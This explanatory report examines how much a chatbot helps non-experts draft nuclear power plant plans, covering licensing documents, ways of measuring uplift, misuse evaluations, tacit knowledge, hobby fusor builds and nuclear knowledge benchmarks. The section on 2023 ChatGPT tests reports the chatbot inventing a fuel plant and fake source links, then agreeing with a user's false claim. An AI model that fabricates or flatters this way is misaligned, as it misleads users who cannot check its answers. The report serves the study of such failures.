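# Can Ordinary Users Draft Plans for a Nuclear Power Plant with a Chatbot, and What Does It Add?

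## What a nuclear plant's plans contain and how uplift is measured

A nuclear power plant uses the heat from splitting atoms to make steam, which drives a turbine to generate electricity. Most of the difficulty in designing a plant is in the systems that cool the reactor, shut it down, keep radioactive material inside after an accident and supply power when the grid fails. In the United States, a company must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, in writing that a plant will be safe before building it.

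A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes answers, documents and code on request. A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. Anyone, including a novice (someone without training in the field), can ask a chatbot for plans for a nuclear power plant and get back several pages with a reactor type, a power rating and a list of safety systems. How good those pages are depends a lot on what "plans" means. How much the chatbot contributed is a separate question, which depends on what the same person could have produced without it.

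### What "plans" can mean

In the loosest sense, a plant's plans are a concept description, a few pages that name the reactor type, fuel, coolant, power output and rough layout. This helps a utility, an investor or a government decide whether to pay for more work. It is usable if its figures are consistent with each other and with physics. A chatbot asked simply for plans for a nuclear plant usually produces a document of this sort.

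A preliminary design goes further and fixes the main components, their approximate sizes and the criteria they have to meet, so that engineers can start detailed work and a regulator can start asking questions. Under the older US rule, 10 CFR 50.35, which FindLaw reproduces, the NRC may issue a construction permit on incomplete technical information if it finds, among other things, that the applicant has described the principal engineering criteria and identified the major safety features. A newer rule, eCFR's *§ 53.1309 Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), also accepts design features that aren't fully developed, but the applicant has to provide a plan for the missing analysis, research or tests and describe the completed design before getting an operating licence. It is unclear how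 mature a design should be before licensing starts, so *Design Maturity and Regulatory Expectations for Small Modular Reactors*, from the industry's trade body, World Nuclear Association, recommends that vendors of small reactors ask national regulators early.

The safety analysis report comes next. In it, an applicant describes the plant and shows that it stays within safety limits in normal operation and in accidents. For the certification of a standard design, eCFR's *§ 52.47 Contents of applications; technical information* lists 28 items that the final version must include. They cover fire protection, earthquakes, emergency cooling, loss of electrical power and a probabilistic risk assessment, which is a calculation of how likely various chains of failures are.

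For one of these items, the applicant has to assume that radioactive material escapes from the core into the containment while the plant runs at the highest power contemplated for it. The applicant then calculates the dose outside from the containment's leak rate, any cleanup systems and the weather at the site. A person at the edge of the exclusion area, the zone around the reactor that the operator controls, must not receive more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in any two-hour period after the release begins. A chatbot can write "the dose remains below 25 rem" in a second, but the statement is useful only if a reviewer can trace the number back through the calculation to the plant's design bases. eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* defines those as the specific functions that a structure, system or component performs and the values that bound its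 design.

A licence application contains the safety analysis report and material about the applicant and the site. For a construction permit under the newer rule, that material includes preliminary emergency plans, a security report, a fitness-for-duty programme for staff and a description of the applicant's technical qualifications. An application to certify a design also needs an environmental report and a list of inspections, tests and acceptance criteria, so that people can later check the built plant against the design. An application is usable if the NRC can reach a decision from it. Some of the material has little to do with design, and an applicant can't gain technical qualifications by writing a good description of them.

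Construction drawings and specifications set out what a fabricator must make and a site crew must install, including materials, dimensions and tests. They are adequate if the people using them don't have to guess. The certification rule treats them as more detailed than the application, which must contain enough information for an applicant to prepare procurement, construction and installation specifications. The NRC can also require an audit of some finished specifications. Even a certified design, which the rule requires to be "essentially complete", leaves out site-specific elements such as the water intake and the ultimate heat sink, the body of water or other reservoir that finally absorbs the plant's waste heat.

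Quality records are the last kind, and probably the one a novice is least likely to think of. They document that people designed, made, installed and tested things as the specifications required. CustomsMobile's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, a copy of the federal text, applies the quality programme to design, fabrication, construction and testing. Slides from the NRC list its 18 criteria, which include design control, inspection, corrective action and audits. A chatbot could fill in an inspection form, but the record would be a forgery if nobody had done the inspection. The Part 50 definitions also count safety-related analysis and consulting as part of a "basic component", so a wrong calculation can legally be a defect, just as a bad weld can.

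US licensing rules are changing, but a concept description will still not amount to a safety case. On 25 March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, the source of the newer construction-permit rule, which Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes as a voluntary alternative to the existing licensing routes. In July the NRC proposed rewriting large parts of all three routes, with a final version due for commission review around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Another new rule lets applicants reuse data from government demonstration reactors, though FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* quotes the agency as saying that they must still meet all its requirements. The staged approach also appears in international guidance. The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft guide, *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2025),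 follows a plant through siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning.

### Uplift and its two measures

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a language model than similar people do without one. The baseline is what people can do without the model, usually with internet search, books and public documents.

Much of the work on uplift concerns misuse. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the extra capacity for harm that someone gains from a frontier model (one of the most advanced available), compared with what ordinary tools such as search engines would have allowed. The same comparison works for a harmless task such as drafting a reactor concept, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that findings from benign tasks don't readily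 generalise to malicious ones.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) records three conflicting uses of "uplift". The research organisation RAND applies the term to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. RAND's sense is the closest to the one needed for a novice planning a nuclear plant, but the measured effect can also be negative, because people sometimes do worse with help.

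If p is the probability that a person succeeds at the task, there are two natural ways to express uplift:

- difference = p(with model) − p(without model)
- ratio = p(with model) / p(without model)

The ratio is also called the risk ratio, and a value of 1 means the model makes no difference. An invented example shows why one measure isn't enough. If 1% of novices succeed without a model and 4% succeed with one, the ratio is 4, but the difference is three percentage points. Of every 100 novices who use the model, three succeed who would otherwise have failed, and 96 still fail. If the rates are instead 0.001% and 0.004%, the ratio is still 4, but it takes 100,000 users to produce three extra successes, which is almost no practical effect for anyone deciding whether to rely on the tool. A rise from 40% to 80% has a ratio of only 2 but changes the outcome for 40 people in every 100.

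The difference also leaves out how many people try. The number of extra successes is the difference multiplied by the number of attempts. If ten million people attempted the second task, the model would add 300 successes, which would not be negligible if each one did serious harm. The two rates and the likely number of attempts are more informative than either summary figure.

Vaccaro and colleagues use the ratio U = HAI/H as their primary metric, where HAI is the performance of the human with the AI and H is that of the human alone. If the person could not do the task at all without the AI, H is zero and U is infinite. They treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if H really is zero, but a trial only estimates H from a sample, so it can measure zero when the true rate is higher. Suppose a model adds nothing, the true success rate is 1%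 with or without it, and each group has 25 people. The chance that nobody succeeds in the group without the model is about 78%, and the chance that at least one person succeeds in the other group is about 22%, so about 17% of such trials would show infinite uplift. Groups of 25 are not unusually small. OpenAI used them in a trial of research tasks related to biological threats, which had the most participants of any trial whose size Vaccaro and colleagues could list.

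Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of public evaluations on harmful tasks has a second problem. Five of the nine evaluations it lists yield ratios, between 0.94 and 2.5, but these are ratios of task or quality scores, so a doubled score doesn't mean a doubled chance of success. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that ratios can be compared across different kinds of measure because they have no units, which seems too strong. If a novice's reactor plan scores 30 without a chatbot and 60 with one, the ratio is 2. If the graders had also given every plan 20 points for a tidy table of contents, the same plans would score 50 and 80, and the ratio would fall to 1.6 even though the difference was still 30 points.

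### Why judging the output is not enough

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that AI safety testing relies too heavily on benchmarks, expert ratings and red teaming. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure the model by itself. Expert raters, such as an engineer grading a chatbot's plan, judge what the model wrote without seeing what a user would have done with it. In red teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model and usually stop once they get it. None of these methods normally measures what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

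They ask for at least three test conditions. In the first, people work alone, with search and the other ordinary tools they would have. In the second, the AI works alone, and in the third, people work with the AI. Comparing the first and third gives uplift. The second is easy to leave out, but it shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed along the model's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which is the performance of the pair divided by that of whichever partner does better alone. A novice asking for a power plant may add nothing, in which case the plan is only as good as the model. The novice may also make the plan worse, for instance by talking the model into a smaller safety margin because the first answer looked expensive.

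Testing a model's outputs alone is still useful. If a model gets a cooling calculation wrong and the user can't tell, the two together will probably get it wrong too, and we can suspect this without a large trial. Trials can also take months, while models change much faster, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. They propose using statistical models to forecast uplift from benchmark scores between trials. Model-only tests could then supplement trials, provided that somebody has first checked how well the scores predict what people achieve.

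### Choices that change the answer

Uplift depends first on who the user is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which an outcome becomes feasible, and each actor starts with some rungs of the ladder already in place: expertise, money, materials, staff, legal authority. A model adds some of the missing rungs. The essay is about harmful outcomes, but the image also fits a power plant well. A novice may gain a great deal of vocabulary and structure and still be far from able to build a plant. An engineer from another field can check units and spot an absurd pressure value, and may get further with the same answers. A nuclear specialist learns little from the text but might save days of drafting. A utility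 with a site, a budget and a licensing department could use that time to file its application earlier.

Studies of uplift also have to define "novice". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse that set different limits for different fields. Participants in the nuclear group needed no prior knowledge and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. Those in the radiological group needed at least one college-level course that covered radiation. Both groups count as non-experts, but they would start a reactor plan with different levels of knowledge. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to state how they define "novice" in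 practice.

The baseline is getting harder to define. STREAM (ChemBio) points out that search engines now have AI built in, and that people in a search-only control group can use a chatbot at home after hours. Both would make the measured uplift too small. Using search plus older models as the baseline instead measures what the newest model adds for someone who already had last year's. For someone who can afford it, the realistic alternative may be a hired consultant. Compared with a consultant, a chatbot could save a lot of money and still produce a worse plan.

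The definition of success probably affects the result most. A hypothetical study might compare two groups of 1,000 novices, one with search and one with a chatbot (these numbers are invented too). If success means a convincing text, perhaps 100 succeed with search and 900 with the chatbot, a gain of 80 percentage points. If it means a correct calculation of how the core cools after shutdown, perhaps 5 and 20 succeed, a gain of 1.5 points. If it means a design that the NRC would license, the count may well be zero in both groups, which makes the difference zero and the ratio, 0/0, undefined. A working plant is harder still, because it requires an organisation with staff and money as well as a document. Someone could report any of these results as "the uplift" with correct arithmetic.

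Text is also the easiest output to grade, but its scores are the easiest to inflate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length. For example, a grader who counts headings will judge a chatbot's safety analysis report complete if it includes every heading. The problem is harder in the misuse studies. Gupta and colleagues followed good practice by having experts rate accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which plans came from people with a model. But nobody carried out the plans, because doing so would have been dangerous, so the likelihoods are expert guesses.

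A related choice is whether the user starts from nothing. Gupta and colleagues separate plans that people wrote with the model from the start and plans that they first wrote alone and then revised with it. There is no reason to expect the same uplift for a novice with a blank page, who is in the first situation, as for an engineer who pastes in an existing design and asks what is missing, who is in the second.

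Whether the model is a chatbot or an agent also matters. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can search files, run programs and correct its work over many steps. A chatbot can state a fuel temperature without any calculation behind it. An agent with a reactor simulation program could write the input file (a description of the reactor in the format the program requires), run it, read the error message and try again. The final number could still be wrong, since the file may describe the wrong reactor, but a specialist could check the work. A null result with a plain chatbot is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would add. Vaccaro and colleagues list tool access, retrieval (giving a model passages from chosen documents to use when it answers), extra computing time and practice with the model among the conditions that a study should fix in advance.

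Researchers also disagree about when a measured gain counts as uplift. Gupta and colleagues call uplift material only if it is at least 10% of the scale and statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the test when there are many comparisons. It must also appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Vaccaro and colleagues worry that such corrections can hide real risks, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and they want both corrected and uncorrected results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for novel causal claims. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), after piloting its protocol with volunteers, rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies and favours describing how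 people work with the AI and react to errors. The same data could therefore count as uplift under one rule but not another. For a benign question such as drafting plans for a plant, a description of where novices get stuck may be more useful than a verdict, though it wouldn't show how common those problems are.

Several kinds of evidence exist on chatbots and nuclear plants, but none covers every step from asking a chatbot for plans to building a plant.

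| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Public record and case reports | What a person can find without a model; that somebody got a certain distance | How often others would get as far |
| Tests of models alone | Whether a model answers or calculates correctly on set tasks | What a user would do with the answer |
| Experiments with novices | The gain from a given model on a given task, against a stated baseline | The gain on untested tasks or with later models |
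| Specialists' use of models | Where trained people save time and which errors they catch | What a novice would gain |
| Records of real reactor projects | Which work, people and approvals a plant needs | How much of that work a model could do |
| Assessments of misuse | How experts rate plans and which barriers they expect to remain | Whether a plan would succeed in practice |

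## What the public record offers and what non-specialists have made of it

Anyone with an internet connection can read a real safety analysis report without a chatbot, because the NRC publishes much of what reactor companies send it. The baseline for judging what a chatbot adds therefore looks high. But the published documents have large gaps, and most of the people known to have got far with public sources had training or help from other people.

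### What anyone can read

The biggest collection is ADAMS, the NRC's online document library. According to the NRC's *ADAMS Public Documents*, it holds more than 3 million full-text documents that the agency has released since November 1999, with several hundred more added every day. A separate catalogue lists over 2 million older items. These totals include routine paperwork, such as changes to the agency's own contracts, so the amount of material on reactor design is smaller.

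The applications are probably the most useful documents for someone planning a plant. NuScale, an American company, applied to the NRC to certify a small reactor that it planned to build as factory-made modules. The NRC's *Application Documents for the NuScale US600 Design* lists the application in ten parts, including the final safety analysis report. That report has two tiers, a high-level description of the plant and the more detailed material behind it. Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators* puts the application at about 12,000 pages.

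Those pages rest on a much larger body of work. NuScale spent over $500 million and more than 2 million hours developing the information for the application, according to The Electricity Forum's *US NRC issues final safety evaluation for NuScale SMR*. It also submitted 14 separate reports on particular topics and gave the NRC more than 2 million pages of supporting information for audits. Each page of the application therefore has roughly 170 pages of supporting information and 170 hours of work behind it, or about a month of one person's time. Page counts are a crude measure, since computer output fills pages quickly, but the application is still mostly a summary of earlier work. The documents that NRC staff read in an audit usually stay with the company.

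The rest of the free material is mostly for learning. The US Department of Energy's Fundamentals Handbooks, written to train staff at its nuclear facilities, explain reactor physics, heat transfer, fluid flow and instrumentation at a fairly basic level. University textbooks go further and can be borrowed from a library or bought second-hand. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts its safety standards and guides online for free. For calculations, readers can download OpenMC, an open-source program that simulates how neutrons travel through a reactor. It can estimate whether a given core would sustain a chain reaction, but not whether the pumps are big enough.

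The best plan a novice could get from the public record without a chatbot is probably a copy of an existing design. The NuScale documents describe a coherent plant that the NRC has reviewed, so a careful summary of them would be better than most plans a novice could invent. But the copy is only good for the original plant. If the novice raises the power of each module, the accident analyses no longer apply, and redoing them takes data and skills that the copied text doesn't supply.

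### What the public record leaves out

Some of the missing data are commercial secrets. The NRC's *Protection of Sensitive Information* lists what the agency withholds from applications for nuclear power facilities: trade secrets, confidential commercial or financial information, staff members' personal and medical records, and details of physical and cyber security. Companies have to mark the pages they want withheld. Under the rule on eCFR, the agency does not have to check unmarked documents and may publish them.

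Marking a page doesn't guarantee secrecy either. *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that a company must state the specific harm that disclosure would cause. Even when the information is confidential, the NRC must weigh the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for a decision.

The public record can omit material that would help a novice learn, such as reviewers' comments on how a reactor behaves when something goes wrong. In November 2022, NRC staff sent NuScale a letter with 99 "significant" observations on documents the company had submitted ahead of an application. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER 2023), which is critical of the NuScale project, reports that the public copy omits all 11 observations about accidents and reactor transients (sudden changes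 in conditions such as power or pressure).

A chatbot trained on public text can't recover a value that was never made public, though it can estimate one from similar reactors. The estimate may be good enough for a concept description but not for a safety analysis, where the applicant has to show where the number came from. On the page, the estimate looks just like a real value, so a novice may not realise that the real one is missing.

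The NRC withholds security details for a different reason. Reyes (2004), *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, records that in May 2004 the commissioners told staff to write guidance for withholding information from the public if adversaries were likely to find it useful. The NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors* describes a table, which the agency revises periodically, of how to treat such material by subject. Safeguards Information is a separate category with tighter limits, and the NRC's *Information Security* refers to regulations that specify the kinds of people who may see it.

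A chatbot working from public text can't fill this gap, but a novice's plan doesn't need the missing material, because an existing plant's security plan describes that plant's own site and staff. A new applicant has to write a security plan for its own site, and the rules for doing so are largely public.

The US export control regulations known as Part 810 restrict help as well as documents. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists controlled nuclear activities and includes the transfer of technology for developing, producing or using equipment designed for them. According to the department, the regulations apply to commercial power plants and research reactors, and a transfer may take the form of a physical document, an electronic file or a person's knowledge and expertise. An American engineer who advises a foreign reactor project by phone may therefore need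 authorisation, even without sending any documents.

How much this matters depends on the country. The department gives a general authorisation for many transfers to countries on a list. It added Thailand in May 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026). Exporters may need specific permission for transfers to other countries.

Part 810 doesn't cover publicly available information, publicly available technology or the results of fundamental research. A chatbot that explains an NRC document to someone abroad is therefore mostly providing information that the regulations don't cover. It is less clear how the exclusion would apply to an agent that produces a new reactor calculation for a foreign user, because the result wasn't public before the agent produced it.

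Export controls also apply to some simulation programs, including MCNP, a standard program for neutron calculations from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which users need a licence to use. A chatbot can't supply MCNP, but it can explain how to use OpenMC, which does many of the same calculations, so lacking MCNP is a fairly small obstacle. Replacing the technical assistance is harder, because a customer who hires reactor engineers is paying largely for their experience.

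### What three physicists did with a library

The best-known test of how much people can do with open literature comes from weapons research. In spring 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs US nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment. It asked two young physicists with new doctorates to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources alone. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The laboratory expected the project to last a year, but it took about three, with the physicists working part-time. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, reports the project's conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

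It isn't certain that the physicists succeeded. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes a critique in the laboratory's own report by F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who thought the physicists' confidence in their result was unwarranted. The laboratory's more detailed calculations, using programs that the three didn't have, didn't match some of their figures. The historian Alex Wellerstein adds that nothing in the report implies that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. But one of the physicists recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told them afterwards that it would have worked. Nobody built the design, and the government has removed most of the technical content from the public version of the report, so outsiders can't settle the question.

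The experiment shows that trained people can get a long way towards a paper design by reading. It gives much less reason to expect the same of an ordinary user. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory hired selectively, especially among researchers with new doctorates, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with a PhD. They also had the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical support. Although they were new to weapons design, their physics training made them much better able than most people to notice when a source was wrong or a calculation had failed.

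The laboratory also tried to keep its own experts from helping by accident. The physicists could communicate with the committee that supervised them only in writing, because they might have learned which idea to drop from the expression of someone who knew the answer. Most amateur projects have no such rule. A novice who shows a draft to an engineer can learn something from the engineer's reaction that wasn't in any document, and a later account of the project may not mention it.

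### Whether documents are enough

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since nobody learns it from a list of instructions.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. If it exists only in people, it is lost when designers stop working without training successors. Later designers would still have the textbooks but would have to repeat something like the original invention. In that limited sense, the sociologists argued, the world could "uninvent" the weapons.

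*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary by MacKenzie and Spinardi, covers some of the history of building atomic weapons. The physicists of the wartime US project expected the design work to be easy once they had the materials, but Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union then obtained a detailed description of an American weapon through a spy and took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain also took longer, although several British scientists had worked on the US project. Decades later, American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even very large simulation programs hadn't removed the need for human judgement.

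The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks. The country was also building an industry to produce the material after a devastating war, so the four years don't measure the delay from missing know-how alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the effort that production took, and they accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together something crude reasonably quickly.

Dennis takes a more moderate position in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). He argues that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. He also points out that this obstacle can shrink as know-how moves into equipment. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a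 machine and train people to use it.

Dennis also gives an example that supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. When the United States opened Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and their first two tests still failed. They were also trying new materials and methods, so inexperience wasn't the only possible cause. But if trained staff with the complete written record could fail twice, a novice with only the public part has little reason for confidence.

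For a power plant, Dennis's view seems closer to the truth. A secret weapons programme can't advertise for people who already have the know-how, so it has to rediscover much of what it can't read. A utility can openly hire experienced engineers and buy pumps from a company that has made them for decades. Missing know-how therefore doesn't make the plant impossible, because a utility can pay for it, but that doesn't help a novice with only a chatbot.

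Whether a chatbot can supply tacit knowledge depends on why the knowledge is missing from the documents. Some of it, such as the feel of a good weld, can't be put into words, so training text can't contain it. People haven't bothered to write down some of it, and a model could learn that part if they did. Some of what looks tacit to a beginner is already in print, perhaps in a forum post or an appendix that the beginner would never have found. Chatbots probably help most with this last kind, because the beginner only needed to find it.

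### What people got from ChatGPT in 2023

The first reports of people trying chatbots on nuclear questions date from a few months after ChatGPT's release. *ChatGPT* (Pan, 2023), a March 2023 essay from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes a series of informal tests. The chatbot gave a plausible design for a molten-salt reactor, a type cooled and often fueled by molten salt. It also identified suppliers of fuel for a Russian reactor type. Pan was a graduate student in nonproliferation with a master's degree in area studies, and the essay doesn't include the reactor design or say that an engineer checked it. "Plausible" therefore means here that the design looked right to an informed reader who wasn't a reactor designer. Many users would be no better able to judge it.

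Pan was better able to check the answers about fuel because he knew the industry. ChatGPT listed a Russian-owned fuel plant in Kazakhstan that doesn't exist, and gave it a town, a founding year, a capacity of 120 tonnes a year and a quotation from its director. When Pan asked for sources, ChatGPT produced titles and links to non-existent pages on the websites of real organisations. When he objected that there was no such plant in that town, ChatGPT moved the plant to another town. He then claimed, as a test, that Kazakhstan had two fuel plants, and ChatGPT agreed and put the second one in the original town.

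The last exchange is probably the most worrying for a novice, who might ask a chatbot to reconsider as a way of checking its work. Here the chatbot followed the user's suggestion, right or wrong. Pan could set a trap because he already knew there was only one plant. Someone who asks whether a cooling system is really large enough, without knowing the answer, could get agreement whether or not it is.

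A lawyer at the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, had a similar experience that year, described in the institute's *A Nuclear Lawyer Takes ChatGPT for a Spin*. The lawyer found ChatGPT's explanations of basic matters, such as what the NRC is, thorough and easy to follow. But ChatGPT then called hydropower the country's largest carbon-free source, at 7% of US electricity, in the same answer that gave nuclear power 20%. It also said that an NRC commissioner was dismissed in 1989, though the person it named had never served on the commission. Anyone could catch the first error by comparing the two percentages, but the lawyer, who had nearly 20 years in the field, still checked the NRC's list of former commissioners to be sure about the second.

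Neither test is a good guide to how often current models make mistakes, because both were informal and used a chatbot that is now more than three years old. They are more useful for showing how users catch errors. The user either spotted the error in the answer itself or knew enough to be suspicious and looked it up. A novice can always catch errors that are evident from the answer, but will often miss those that take background knowledge to suspect.

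### Two fusors

The best-documented hobby project done with a chatbot's help is a fusor, a small vacuum chamber in which a high voltage accelerates charged particles of deuterium, a form of hydrogen, so that some of them collide and fuse. Students and hobbyists have built fusors for years. A fusor uses more energy than it releases. It is also much easier to shut down safely than a power reactor, because the reaction stops when the builder switches off the voltage. A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and much of a plant's safety design exists to remove that heat.

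In August 2024 Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a 20-year-old mathematics student from the University of Waterloo in Canada, announced that he had built a fusor in his bedroom in a couple of weeks. In a post that TechSpot reproduces, he credited the chatbot Claude and claimed "zero hardware experience". Core Memory's *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor*, by a journalist who visited him in San Francisco, adds that he had built greenhouses as a teenager and had helped someone build experimental housing shortly before the fusor. He said that everything he learned from the housing work went into the fusor.

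He also had a lot of human help. A friend told him about fusor.net, a website where hobbyists collect information on building the devices. He contacted dozens of people who had tried to build one, and they gave him advice and warned him that the high voltage and X-rays could kill him. He put his emails with them into Claude, along with parts lists, diagrams and sections of books, so many of its answers drew on what experienced builders had told him. TechSpot adds that other engineers on campus helped. Claude still seems to have helped substantially. Zafar reports in *Man Allegedly Achieves Nuclear Fusion At Home* that it helped him sort through documentation and debugging instructions, while OpenAI's o1 pro cleared up questions about wiring and assembly.

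It is less clear what he had achieved. When the journalist visited, the machine produced light and noise. In early 2025 Nazoordeen ran a 36-hour livestream to show that it had reached fusion. Zafar put the cost at about $3,000, and the word "allegedly" in Zafar's headline seems fair.

Another young builder, Aidan McMillan, had much better proof that his fusor worked. Gibson (2026), in *First in fusion* for Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that McMillan, a schoolboy in Dallas, started building it at the age of eight and spent four years on it. His parents have no scientific background, but they had founded a workshop for teenagers, bought most of the parts and supervised him. Adults who knew something about electrical hazards also helped. Gibson doesn't mention a chatbot. McMillan explained that only neutrons, not a purple glow, show that a fusor works. A nuclear engineering professor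 travelled to Dallas with a detector and measured at least 150,000 neutrons a second.

The roughly hundredfold difference between Nazoordeen's couple of weeks with Claude and McMillan's four years can't be used to measure Claude's uplift. Nazoordeen was a university student, while McMillan started as a small child who had to look up nearly every word in some of what he read. They also had different helpers and different end points, since Nazoordeen announced his machine when it was running and McMillan had an outside expert count neutrons.

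A better-matched pair wouldn't solve the problem, because a case report gives neither of the two success rates that uplift compares. If Nazoordeen was one of ten people who tried to build a fusor with a chatbot that year, the success rate was at least 10%, but if he was one of 10,000, it may have been tiny. The article would read the same either way, because journalists seldom cover failed attempts. Nobody knows how he would have done with the same emails and friends but without Claude. The case shows that somebody with his background and helpers could get a machine running, and it gives some idea of what the chatbot was useful for.

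### What a chatbot changes about access

The public record was already free, so a chatbot mainly makes it easier to use, most clearly by helping people find things. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #12*, complained that a search of the NRC's library returned at most 1,000 documents even if a million matched. The NRC has since introduced a better search system, so not all of the improvement is due to chatbots. But a keyword search still requires users to know what to type. A novice who has never met the term "ultimate heat sink" won't search for it, yet can ask a chatbot where a plant's waste heat goes and get the term back. Companies now also build tools for nuclear specialists to search the NRC's documents.

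Users can also check fairly easily what a chatbot has found, provided that it links to the document. The links to Pan's fictitious fuel plant led nowhere, as he discovered by clicking on one. A real link takes a little longer to check, because the document may not support the claim.

Translation opens up the public record, including much of the NRC's library, to people who don't read English well. Pan warned that combining public information and making it accessible across languages could also lower the knowledge barrier for people seeking weapons. He added that the quality of an answer varies with the language of the question because the source material varies by language. A reader who can't follow the English original has no easy way to notice a mistranslated condition in a safety rule.

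A chatbot probably saves a beginner the most time by explaining texts. McMillan's mother remembered that he had to look up every word in some of them. A chatbot can explain a whole paragraph, then explain it again more simply, and the lawyer's test suggests that even the 2023 version was good at the basics. This changes who is willing to keep reading, which could matter more than any single answer. Beginners still need practice, because following an explanation of a heat calculation is much easier than doing the next one alone.

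Combining information from many documents may have the largest effect, and it is the hardest to check. The Nth Country Experiment gives a hint of its value. When the US government released the report, it withheld the list of open publications the physicists had used, although every item on the list was public. The reviewers evidently thought that a good selection of public documents was itself worth protecting. Nazoordeen's collection of emails, parts lists and book sections was a harmless version of the same thing, and people who knew which documents mattered helped him assemble it.

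A novice who leaves the selection to the chatbot takes a different risk. The plan might combine the core power from one public application, the coolant pressure from a second and the size of the emergency cooling system from a third. Every number could be correct and sourced, and the plant could still overheat because the cooling system was sized for a smaller core.

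## How models score on nuclear knowledge tests

A plan that mixes correct facts from different plants can fail, and wrong facts make failure much more likely. Benchmarks give some idea of how often models get nuclear facts wrong, but they don't include the user, who might catch a mistake or add one.

Early results were poor. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) tested four small open models on 100 questions written by specialists. The best, Llama 2 7B, got 27 fully right, and a specialist marked another 32 of its answers as nonsensical or off the subject. Some answers were invented online discussions under the usernames of real people. The marking scheme gave three points out of five for a wrong answer on the right topic, so Flan T5 had a higher average than Llama 2 with only 13 correct answers. Acharya and colleagues therefore ranked the models by correct answers. The scores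 are now out of date, since current chatbots are far more capable than any of the four.

### A textbook turned into 1,239 questions

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger successor that a team at Los Alamos built from a single textbook, *Introduction to Nuclear Engineering*. The test has 750 true/false, 206 numeric and 283 short-answer questions. One true/false item states that alpha and beta decay both have continuous energy spectra (false). A short-answer item asks for the name of nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons (isotopes).

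Experts wrote some of the true/false questions, and the numeric questions came from the book's exercises. The team used Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, to generate the rest from passages of the text, then removed incomplete or ambiguous questions by hand. A numeric answer counted as correct if it was within 15% of the reference answer. The team used another language model to check whether each short answer meant the same as the reference.

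Yuchi and colleagues ran nine models three times each. The table gives the average scores of seven.

| Model | True/false | Numeric | Short answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 67% | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 72% | 81% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
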